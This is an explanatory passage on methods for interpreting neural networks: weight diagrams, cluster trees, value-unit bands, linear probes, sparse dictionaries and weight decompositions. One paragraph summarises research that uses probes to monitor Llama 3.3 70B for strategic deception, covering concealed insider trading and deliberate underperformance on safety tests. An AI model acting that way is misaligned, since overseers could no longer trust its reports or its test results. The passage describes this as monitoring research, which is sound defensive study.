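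The psychologist Christopher Green makes a similar objection in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* Gregor Mendel could not observe genes, but his theory made each gene responsible for a particular trait. Similarly, removing the rule for attaching nouns from a symbolic model of grammar stops it from attaching nouns to noun phrases. But if someone asks why a network has unit 123, the answer is probably "No reason in particular". A network with 326 units may predict people's behaviour very well, but nobody would conclude that 326 units govern that behaviour, since 300 or 350 might have done equally well.

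Green imagines a historian who trains a network to predict the outcomes of political uprisings. The network's 72 hidden units supposedly encode "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation of the time". Its predictions are excellent, yet the historian has learned very little about revolutions. The shape-from-shading network is a real example of a network with surplus hidden units that have no function.

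Green accepts that a network could count as a theory if we could interpret what happens inside it. Hinton's labels would be a start, since psychologists could test the claim that people work out relationships using generation and branch of the family. But most of the network's hidden units have no label. The only other option Green sees at present is to treat the units as literal models of neurons. Researchers would then have to use only features that real neurons have. For instance, a single unit in most networks excites some units and inhibits others, but few neurons in the mammalian brain do both.

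One reply is that this asks for the wrong kind of theory. Goldsmith (1998), commenting on Green, cites the psychologist Mark Seidenberg's distinction between descriptive theories, which describe phenomena systematically, and explanatory ones. In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, Seidenberg says connectionism can supply a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. On this view, the theory consists of those principles, not the individual units, so it doesn't matter whether unit 123 has an identifiable function. Green worries that claims about a general type of network are too weak to test, so this reply works only if the principles yield definite predictions about people.

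### Can a network's solution be evidence about ours?

Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, tries to justify learning about minds from networks without claiming that networks resemble brains. He accepts that backpropagation is biologically implausible and begins by distinguishing two kinds of equivalence. Weakly equivalent systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, while strongly equivalent systems also compute them in the same way. Berkeley says that pocket calculators multiply by the *à la russe* method, repeatedly halving one number and doubling the other. For 13 × 7, the halves (ignoring remainders) are 13, 6, 3 and 1, and the doubles are 7, 14, 28 and 56. Adding the doubles beside odd halves gives 7 + 28 + 56 = 91. Children multiplying at school get the same answer, but studying the calculator would tell us nothing about how they do it.

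Berkeley's argument for networks has three premises:

1. Hidden units detect properties of the input that help solve the problem.
2. Evolution tends to produce workable but untidy solutions, like the panda's "thumb", which is an enlarged wrist bone.
3. Researchers learn to prefer elegant solutions, but backpropagation accepts any properties that work.

So networks may find the kind of solution that evolution found, which researchers would probably not think of themselves.

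The argument is weakest where it infers that two solutions are the same because both are untidy. Untidy solutions to one problem can be very different, as a panda's thumb is from a human one. Backpropagation is also less neutral than Berkeley suggests, because the solution it finds depends partly on the number of hidden units, the input code and whether weight decay is used, all of which researchers choose.

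Berkeley suggests that there may be only a few possible solutions, or even one, in reply to the objection that there may be far too many to search. Berkeley and colleagues trained a network to judge whether logical arguments were valid. They analysed the activity of its hidden units and found that it had developed rules closely resembling those in logic textbooks. Researchers can also discard networks that generalise badly or make errors that people don't make.

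The most promising reply is that researchers could train many networks on the same task. If all of them became sensitive to the same input properties, that would be a reason to test whether people are too, though the evidence would have to come from experiments on people. The results of Saxe and colleagues suggest that the properties need not appear in matching units across networks.

Berkeley admits that the whole argument assumes we can find out which properties the hidden units detect. A psychologist who wants to learn about minds from networks therefore still needs a reliable way to interpret hidden units.

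### A model can represent without its parts representing

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) considers networks that scientists use to make predictions. The input and output units stand for quantities in the world, such as a person's height, so Duede accepts that the network as a whole represents something. It is an open question whether its individual parts do too.

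Scientific models vary in this respect. In a linear regression,

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error,

nearly every variable corresponds to some aspect of the thing being modelled. A lattice gas model, by contrast, represents a flowing fluid by points on a grid that change in separate time steps. It reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who took the grid for a fact about water would be mistaken. Duede argues that we generally have no good reason to think trained networks are more like the regression than like the lattice gas.

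One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Its developers observed that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that although each layer combines numbers from the layer before, this doesn't show that it combines concepts. It would do so only if the numbers stood for concepts, which the developers needed to prove rather than assume.

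Duede also argues, less convincingly, that single units are too unstable to have fixed meanings, because changing one training example or repeating the training alters weights throughout the network. Another training run might have produced no nationality unit, but the one in Hinton's network does separate the English from the Italians. The grouping of elements is likewise a real finding about the network that produced it, whatever it shows about chemistry.

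Duede's distinction between "model-directed" and "world-directed" interpretation is more useful for labelling single units. The claim that a unit separates the oldest people from the youngest, and that later layers use the difference, is about the network, and researchers can check it there. The claim that family relationships depend on generation is about families, and we accept it because we already know about them. The label "generation" therefore seems to describe both the network and the world. A scientist who hopes to discover something new about the world from a unit has no such knowledge to rely on.

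If Duede is right, accurate predictions support the network as a whole but not the label on any particular unit. A hidden unit might carry out a step the network needs and still correspond to nothing in the world, like one point in the lattice gas. An analyst who always chooses the best available label would label that unit anyway.

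## Reading activity instead of weights: clusters, bands and probes

Since single hidden units may not correspond to anything in particular, an analyst can record activations instead of reading weights, and look for inputs that produce similar activity across a whole hidden layer. The growth of networks also led researchers to study activations. Hinton's family network had 576 weights. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a year later to pronounce English, had 18,629, counting thresholds.

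Weights were also hard to interpret because they varied between training runs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk from three sets of random starting weights and got three completely different sets of final weights, yet all three hidden layers grouped the inputs in much the same way. Saxe and colleagues later found the same in their linear networks.

### From hidden activity to a tree

NETtalk received seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each of the 26 letters and three for marks such as word boundaries, and only one unit per position was on at a time. These 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The version that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95% of the sounds right on 1,000 common words.

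About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few were easy to label, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. So Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed all 80 together, using hierarchical cluster analysis:

1. Run the words through the trained network and record the hidden activations for each letter.
2. Average the records for each letter-to-sound correspondence, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers.
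3. Compute the distance between every pair of lists, d = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)².
4. Join the closest pair, then the next closest pair of items or groups, and continue until everything is in one tree. The distance between two groups is the distance between their farthest members.

In an invented example, a network with two hidden units produces these activations for four words: "cat" (0.9, 0.1), "dog" (0.8, 0.2), "see" (0.1, 0.7) and "chase" (0.2, 0.9). The method joins "cat" to "dog" at a distance of 0.14, "see" to "chase" at 0.22, and the two pairs at 1.06. Most people would label the branches "nouns" and "verbs", though the calculation uses only distances. The method would also build a tree from four random points, but here the jump from 0.22 to 1.06 makes the two groups look real.

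In NETtalk's tree, the first split separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that, the vowels fell into groups mainly by letter and the consonants by similarity of sound.

Some of this structure came from how Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded the task. The output code described vowels mostly by their height and consonants by types such as "stop" and "nasal", and only vowels carried stress, so the correct outputs for vowels already resembled one another even though no output unit meant "vowel". The grouping of vowels by letter is also weak evidence of learning, because correspondences that share a middle letter share an input unit, which would make their hidden activity similar even in an untrained network. The grouping of consonants with similar sounds, such as "b" and "p", is stronger evidence, because these letters have separate input units and only training could have brought them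 together.

### Nouns and verbs from word order

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used the same method on a network that predicted the next word. The network was recurrent, meaning its hidden layer received its own previous activity along with the current word. It had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units that held the previous hidden activity, and 31 output units.

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, filling templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun". Elman joined the sentences into one stream of about 27,000 words and trained the network on six passes through it. Each word had its own input unit, so the input patterns for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "chase".

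Nobody can predict the next word of such a stream exactly, so the best a network can do is learn how often each word follows a given beginning. Elman's network came close, with an average cosine of 0.916 between its outputs and the true frequencies, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

Elman then averaged the hidden activity for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages. Nouns and verbs formed separate branches. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Elman had written nearly all of these classes into the templates, so he knew what a good answer would look like, as Hinton and Sejnowski had with their early Boltzmann machines.

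Elman then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran 10,000 new sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been. Elman compares this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context. But the network had learned nothing about "zog". If the word used one of the two spare input units, which had been off throughout training, the weights from that unit were still random. The word's place in the tree must therefore have come from the words before it.

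That makes a warning in one of Elman's footnotes more serious. Tony Plate had pointed out that words of the same class tend to follow the same words. Since hidden activity depends on the preceding words, averaging over many contexts could give similar results for all the nouns even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all the individual occurrences as well. The tree was the same down to the level of words, and no occurrence of one word fell in another word's branch, so averaging did not create the tree. But each occurrence still carries traces of the words before it, and only repeating the analysis on an untrained network could show how much of the grouping those traces produce by themselves.

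### Clusters before training

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, looked at untrained networks on another task, the Reber grammar, which is a small set of rules for producing strings of letters. Other researchers had trained recurrent networks to predict the next letter and had credited training with the clusters they found. But they had also published a cluster diagram from before training that already grouped the hidden activity by the most recent letter.

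Kolen gave a network with two hidden units random weights and, without training it, ran it on every Reber string of up to eight letters. The hidden activity clustered by the last two letters. Those letters determine which state the grammar is in, so an analyst who labelled the clusters would have found the grammar's states in a network that had never learned it. Kolen calls the clustering "a property independent of its training".

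The mathematics behind this is short. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider a network with N sigmoid hidden units and small weights, which is how researchers usually start training. Each new symbol then moves any two patterns of hidden activity closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most some C below 1. If two histories end in the same r symbols, the distance between their hidden patterns is at most

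Cʳ√N.

With 16 hidden units and C = ½, two patterns can start as much as 4 apart, but after five shared symbols they are at most 0.125 apart. Strings with the same recent past therefore end up close together, whatever the task.

These clusters let a network predict the next symbol from the last few, often quite well. Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend using predictors extracted from the untrained network as a baseline, and attributing to training only the improvement over that baseline. Sentences with phrases nested inside phrases are a harder test because no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to handle them.

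Clustering also works less well on nested structure. *On the Relationship between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic* compares the clusters in recurrent networks with the states of the machines that define the languages the networks learn. For regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, the clusters matched well, especially in well-trained networks. For context-free languages, which allow nesting, accuracy fell substantially. The paper concludes that clustering is unreliable for recurrent networks that process natural language.

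### The same tree without a network

A second challenge to the trees came from word counts. Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, took 40 million words from online newsgroups and described each of the 1,000 most common words by its neighbours. They counted how often each of the 150 most common words came immediately before it, immediately after it, two places before and two places after, which gave 600 counts for each word. They measured the similarity of two words by the rank correlation between their counts, then built a tree from these similarities.

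Its main branches matched the usual parts of speech, with smaller groups for countries, numbers and subject pronouns. The words most similar to "south" included "east", "west" and "north", but also, oddly, "war" and "tv". Finch and Chater left out a few items with no clear part of speech, such as single letters, and reported that under 5% of the rest were in the wrong place. They had named each branch after the most common kind of word in it, so the figure measures how uniform the branches were more directly than whether a grammarian would have grouped the words the same way.

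Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, used Finch and Chater's research to challenge cluster analyses of networks. The philosopher Andy Clark had suggested that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was the closest thing a neural network had to a theory of the rules it follows. Thornton replied that if ordinary statistics give the same categories, the clusters "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question" and instead describe the text the networks were trained on.

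This argument is right about mechanism. A table of counts has no hidden units, so a tree that can come from either the table or the network can't reveal how the network computes its predictions. The argument is less convincing as a claim that the tree is not about the network at all. The regularities were in Elman's sentences, but a network could have failed to learn them. It could also have predicted well with hidden activity arranged quite differently, as Braun and colleagues' elephants suggest. The grouping of nouns in the hidden layer is therefore a fact about the network, provided an untrained network doesn't group them too. Thornton also acknowledges that the evidence covers only language and one kind of network.

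### Correct answers in the wrong cluster

A tree can also fail to show things a network has learned. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria studied a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units. It correctly pronounced all 2,998 of its one-syllable training words and 98.8% of a standard set of made-up words. When Bullinaria clustered the averages for 65 letter-to-sound correspondences, the tree looked sensible, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in their own branches.

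Clustering was misleading for individual words. In a tree of 72 words containing "i", the short vowel of "give" fell among the long vowels, next to "gibe", and the long vowel of "pint" fell among the short ones, next to "tint". The network pronounced such exceptions correctly, but someone reading the tree would conclude that it had learned only the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel.

The tree is misleading because its distances count all 300 hidden units equally, while the network doesn't. Each output unit sums the hidden activity using its own weights, so a small difference in activity can change the output a lot and a large one can leave it unchanged, depending on the direction of the difference. Most of the distances were also similar. In the tree of "i" words they averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so there were no large gaps like the one between the nouns and verbs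 in the invented example.

Bullinaria had more success by going back to the weights. For each sound, the total

Σ wᵢhᵢ − θ

combines the hidden activations hᵢ with the output unit's own weights wᵢ and threshold θ. Plotting the total for the long "i" against the total for the short "i" separated the two sounds cleanly, and "pint" now lay on the correct side, close to the boundary. This works because each output unit stands for one sound and there is only one hidden layer.

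### Bands within a single unit

Another method reads the activity of single units instead of their weights. It works on networks of "value units", which Michael Dawson and Don Schopflocher introduced in 1992. Unlike a sigmoid unit, a value unit has a bell-shaped response, so it is most active when its total input is close to a particular value and inactive when the input is much higher or lower. After training, a value unit's activations often form separate bands.

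Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes how he, Dawson and colleagues analysed the logic network from which they recovered textbook-like rules. The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units, and it classified 576 short arguments by type and validity. For each hidden unit, they plotted one dot per argument along a line from low to high activity, adding random vertical scatter so that the dots didn't hide one another. They marked off the bands by eye, then looked for "definite features" in each band. A definite feature is an input unit with the same value for every argument in the band, or a pair of input units whose values always agree or always differ.

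Hidden unit 8 gave the clearest result:

| Band | Arguments | Mean activation | Input units 3 and 4 | Connective in the first premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | if … then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | not both … and |

The 576 arguments are very unlikely to have sorted so neatly by chance, and Berkeley calls the unit a connective detector. But the means of bands A and B, 0.03 and 0.11, differ by only 0.08. If the rest of the network responds to these values in almost the same way, the unit mostly picks out "not both … and", and calling it a detector of three connectives overstates what it does. The unit's outgoing weights would help determine whether this is the case.

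Most units were harder to label. For example, Berkeley found no simple label for hidden unit 3 as a whole. In that unit, 456 of the 576 arguments fell into a band near zero with no definite features, and the other bands depended on combinations of properties, such as how the letter in the conclusion related to a letter in the first premise.

The bands were easier to interpret together. Every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same pattern of bands across the ten hidden units, including band B, the "if … then" band, in unit 8. The definite features of that pattern matched the textbook rule, except that the network did not check whether B was negated in one place and not in the other, because the training problems never required it to. This omission supports the method, since someone who merely projected the textbook rule onto the network would not have left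 a piece out.

This method relies on judgement both to draw the bands and to turn a list of features into a label. Small bands need particular care. If the 14 inputs were independent coin tosses, a band of five arguments would have about one constant input and six perfectly matched pairs of inputs by chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such patterns in a band of 192 arguments.

### Probes: choosing the label first

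With clusters and bands, the calculation comes first and the analyst names the result. A probe reverses this order. The analyst chooses a label, such as "noun", marks examples of it, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed. In a linear probe, the prediction depends on whether

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c

is positive, where the h's are activations and training sets the v's and c.

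Choosing the label first has an advantage because a probe for nouns can fail on new examples, whereas an analyst looking at a finished cluster tree can try names until one fits. But training fits the probe to the label, so the probe can create the match it is supposed to detect.

Bullinaria ran into this problem with discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups. With 160 examples of long and short "i" and 300 hidden units, the separation was essentially perfect, but it was just as good when Bullinaria assigned the examples to the two groups at random. When there are more hidden units than examples, a plane that separates the groups nearly always exists, however the examples are labeled.

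A standard formula shows how quickly this freedom grows. A linear probe on d units can divide n items into two groups in

1 + C(n − 1, 1) + C(n − 1, 2) + … + C(n − 1, d)

ways, including the one that leaves a group empty, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. (The items must not be arranged in some special way, such as all on one line.) For the 24 people in Hinton's family network, the formula gives these figures, leaving out the division with an empty group:

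| Units available to the probe | Divisions it can produce | Share of all divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | about 1 in 365,000 |
| 6 | 145,498 | about 1 in 58 |
| 12 | 5,546,381 | about 2 in 3 |

A probe that used all six person units might also have detected each person's sex, which no single unit encoded, but one in 58 random groupings of the people would have passed the same test. With 12 units and one pattern of activity for each person, a probe's failure would be surprising. Layers in large language models have thousands of units, so probes need many examples and should be judged by their scores on examples left out of their training.

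Even that score can mislead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) pointed out that a probe for parts of speech can succeed by memorising words. If it learns that the activity for "dog" goes with "noun", it will also be right about "dog" in new sentences, even if the network has no general representation of nouns. Their remedy is a control task. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 12. Since these labels mean nothing, a probe can learn them only by memorising. Then

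selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a flexible probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its high score is weak evidence about the network. A simpler probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, which is much better evidence despite its slightly lower accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, a 2018 language model, were not selective. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were substantially more selective on the second, so it was no longer obvious which layer represented parts of speech better.

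A selective probe shows that the activations carry information in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. Bullinaria could compare the probe's direction with the network's own, since the output weights gave the direction the network used to tell long "i" from short. In the network with 300 hidden units, the direction from discriminant analysis was 113° away from the network's. A version adjusted until it classified every example correctly was still 63° away. (At 90°, two directions have nothing in common.) In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angles were 24° and 3°. The larger network's spare units had allowed many directions that classified the examples correctly but had little to do with how the network got its answers.

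Researchers also use probes to monitor language models, where the choice of label matters just as much. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on more realistic cases in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones, but they still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

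The probe is unlikely to be relying on memorised words, since it succeeds on such different cases. But the researchers decided which examples counted as deceptive, and the probe may respond to something that usually accompanies deception, such as playing a role or discussing wrongdoing. It can still be used as a monitor as long as the two keep occurring together. Showing that the model represents deception requires examples where one occurs without the other, and a test of whether changing the activity along the probe's direction also changes the model's behaviour.

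## Reading weights in modern networks

A probe can detect information in a layer, but finding out how the network computed it requires tracing signals through the weights. This tracing is a large part of mechanistic interpretability. Most weights in a modern network connect unlabelled hidden units, so much of the effort goes into finding rows and columns of the weight matrices that have an interpretable meaning.

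### Labelled units first

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They first labelled its hidden units by looking at photographs that excited each unit strongly and at images generated by activation maximisation, the method that Offert discusses. Then they examined the weights between the labelled units.

InceptionV1 applies the same hidden units at every position in the image, so the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A unit that responds to cars has positive weights in the upper part of its grid from a window detector and in the lower part of its grid from a wheel detector, so it is most active when windows appear above wheels. Olah and colleagues called a set of units and connections like this a circuit.

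Each grid resembles a Hinton diagram, but the image determines each square's position, so an analyst can't rearrange the squares to bring out a pattern. The labels could also have turned out wrong, since positive wheel weights at the top of the grid would have cast doubt on either "car" or "wheel". Harnad's complaint still partly applies because people chose all three labels by looking at pictures, but these labels had to fit the weights as well as each other.

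The method requires labels for the units at both ends of each connection. The car unit had strong connections to several units in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network was storing the car feature among units that also served other purposes, an idea that shaped much of the later research.

### Attention heads from token to token

Language models have readable labels at both the input and the output, because they process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The layers read from this list and add to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token. Nobody knows in advance what the individual numbers in the residual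 stream mean.

Elhage and colleagues made use of this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied attention heads, each of which compares a query from the current token with a key from every earlier one and attends most to the tokens whose keys match. If E holds the embeddings, Q the query weights and K the key weights, then

EᵀQᵀKE

is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry gives the strength with which one token attends to another.

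The labels return because the multiplication sums over all the internal axes. In a small invented example, tokens a and b have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query weights are (2, 0), and the key weights are (0, 3). Token a has a query of 2 and token b has a key of 3, so a attends to b with strength 6, and the other three entries in the table are 0. Mixing the axes with the matrix A that turned the nationality and generation units into sum and difference units changes the embeddings to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The compensating query and key weights are (1, 1) and (1.5, −1.5). A Hinton diagram of the weights would look different, but a's query is still 1 + 1 = 2 and b's key is still 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and the table is unchanged.

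A second product runs from the attended token, through the head's value and output matrices, to the scores for the next token. It shows how attending to a token changes those scores. Elhage and colleagues used the two products to explain a kind of mistake. Suppose that "in" and "at" both attend back to "keep", and that attending to "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". The head then helps to produce "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because which scores it raises depends only on the token it attends to. A good reading of weights should lead to predictions like this, which anyone can check by running the model.

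One small language model that researchers have since analysed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so each of these tables has about 2.5 billion entries, although a head's query and key matrices contain fewer than 200,000 weights. An analyst doesn't have to label the rows and columns, but still has to summarise the entries, for instance by calling a head a "copying head".

The approach works best in a model with one attention layer and nothing else. In deeper models, the input to each head also includes the output of earlier layers. Transformers also contain MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which are ordinary hidden layers that process each position separately. Researchers usually call their hidden units neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so one can't simply multiply together the matrices on either side of it.

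### Three features in two dimensions

Even with labelled inputs, there may be no unit for each feature. Suppose a layer has two units but has to carry three features. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, 0.87), v₃ = (−½, −0.87)

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions for the features that are present. To recover feature 1, the next layer multiplies the activity by v₁ entry by entry, adds up the products, and sets any negative result to zero with a ReLU. It recovers the other features the same way.

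| Features present | Activity of the two units | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single active feature perfectly and two active features at half strength, but all three together cancel out. It is still worthwhile if features are rare. If each one is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will occur together in only about three inputs in 10,000.

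This way of storing more features than there are units is called superposition. In a Hinton diagram of the example, the first unit's weights from the three features would be 1, −½ and −½, and the second unit's would be 0, 0.87 and −0.87. An analyst might decide that the first unit detects feature 1 and that the second compares features 2 and 3. Both descriptions match the squares, but neither shows that the layer treats all three features alike.

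### Looking for directions with a sparse dictionary

If features are directions and only a few are active at once, a computer can search for the directions. As Anthropic (2023) explained, the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The proposed remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on. It approximates each pattern of activity h as

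h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where no f is negative and most are zero. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's.

The small example shows why the penalty helps. If the dictionary contains the three original directions, the pattern (−½, 0.87) needs one entry with f = 1. If it contains only directions along the two unit axes, the same pattern needs two entries, ½ and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Over many inputs with rare features, the penalty therefore favours the original directions.

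The researcher chooses the dictionary's size and the strength of the penalty, and these choices affect what counts as a feature. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In the extreme, it could contain a separate entry for every input. The features also have no labels, so researchers usually give a language model passages that strongly activate a feature and have it describe what the passages have in common.

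Dictionaries also provide new rows and columns for a table of weights. A variant called a transcoder imitates a whole MLP block with sparse features. In Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

a × (d · e),

where a is the earlier feature's activity, d is the direction it writes and e is the direction the later feature reads. This has the same form as Sanger's contribution analysis, an activation times a weight. The part in brackets stays fixed after training, so researchers can calculate it without running any text through the model.

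Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a method called WeightLens on these fixed connections. It compares a feature's reading direction with the embedding of every token and keeps the tokens whose scores lie far above the rest (four standard deviations for GPT-2). It then finds earlier features with unusually strong connections (a threshold of three standard deviations) and adds the tokens already attached to them. Finally, it runs the model on the candidate tokens and discards any that don't activate the feature.

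The last step matters because a table this large will contain some large weights by chance. If the connections from a layer of 16,384 features were random draws from a bell curve, about 22 of them would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. Real connections can mislead too, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that strong ones do not always hold across contexts because many features depend on the surrounding text. They also cite earlier research in which connection strengths averaged over a dataset often differed a lot from the raw weights.

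WeightLens described features that respond to particular tokens at least as well as existing methods did, without using a dataset or a language model to write the descriptions, which are just lists of tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues still used a language model to judge the quality of these descriptions. For features that depend on context, they used a second method in which a language model writes the description.

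### Splitting up the weights

A dictionary describes activity, and its own weights are not the ones the network uses. Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the network's weights. The most developed version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

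W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how much of direction v is in the incoming activity and adds a proportional amount of direction u to the output. The singular value decomposition that Saxe and colleagues used has the same form, but it never has more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more, so that three features in two dimensions can have three subcomponents. They train the pieces to meet four conditions:

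1. Together they add up to the original weights.
2. As few as possible matter for any one input.
3. The network gives the same output if one removes any combination of the pieces that don't matter.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Under the third condition, subcomponents don't count as unimportant just because their effects cancel. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass a lenient test for being unimportant, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. During training, a search procedure therefore looks for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

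The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and on average only 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Many have a recognisable role. One responds to "it", and another to joining words such as "and" and "or". When the researchers gave the method between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas the dictionaries used for comparison kept growing. This is good evidence that the size of the decomposition reflects something about the network.

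The evidence that the pieces are the network's real mechanisms is weaker. With only the subcomponents that supposedly mattered, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. It also broke down under a determined search for damaging removals. Its predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps and by 25 after 160, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is not robust to the longer search, but note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token.

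Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to tell from the weights whether a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent make a head attend more or less. But each subcomponent is a matrix uvᵀ, which equals (−u)(−v)ᵀ, so the weights don't determine whether its usual activity is positive or negative. For the same reason, Hinton's nationality unit could be black above white or white above black. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore took the sign from the average activity on real text, which they describe as cheating slightly.

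A language model labeled the subcomponents, but its labels missed that two of them responded mainly to positions near the start of a text. A language model also judged how coherent the subcomponents were. It saw several inputs that activated a subcomponent and had to pick out the one input mixed in with them that didn't. Success shows that the activating inputs have something in common that the judge can detect, but not that the label is right.

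Some researchers have become less interested in decomposing whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this used to be the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months.

### Training a network to have few weights

Hinton used weight decay partly to make his diagram readable. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took this much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most weights to be exactly zero during training, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so a person can follow them all.

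One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues describe closes strings in Python code, where a string must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with. An early neuron is active for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. These labels are easy to defend because the connections lead almost directly back to the tokens. However, Gao and colleagues chose the task, and a weight that helps close strings may do something else in other text.

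Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, ran the model, and recorded where its predictions changed. They then gave the most affected passages to Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, which generated up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. A rule might hold wherever the current token is in a list of numbers. In one model trained on children's stories, zeroing a particular weight mostly affected predictions around words such as "called" and "shouted".

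To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule held. With C₀ for the model's normal prediction error, C₁ for its error without the weight and C₂ for its error after this partial restoration,

recovery = 1 − (C₂ − C₀) / (C₁ − C₀).

They also restored the weight only where the rule did not hold, and called the resulting recovery the inverse. Suppose the normal error is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the error to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the error to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. The pass mark was 0.75. A rule that held everywhere would score 1 while explaining nothing, so they rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all positions.

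They then tested each winning rule on text that had played no part in writing or choosing it. The strictest version used ten separate samples and required the average score to pass reliably. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
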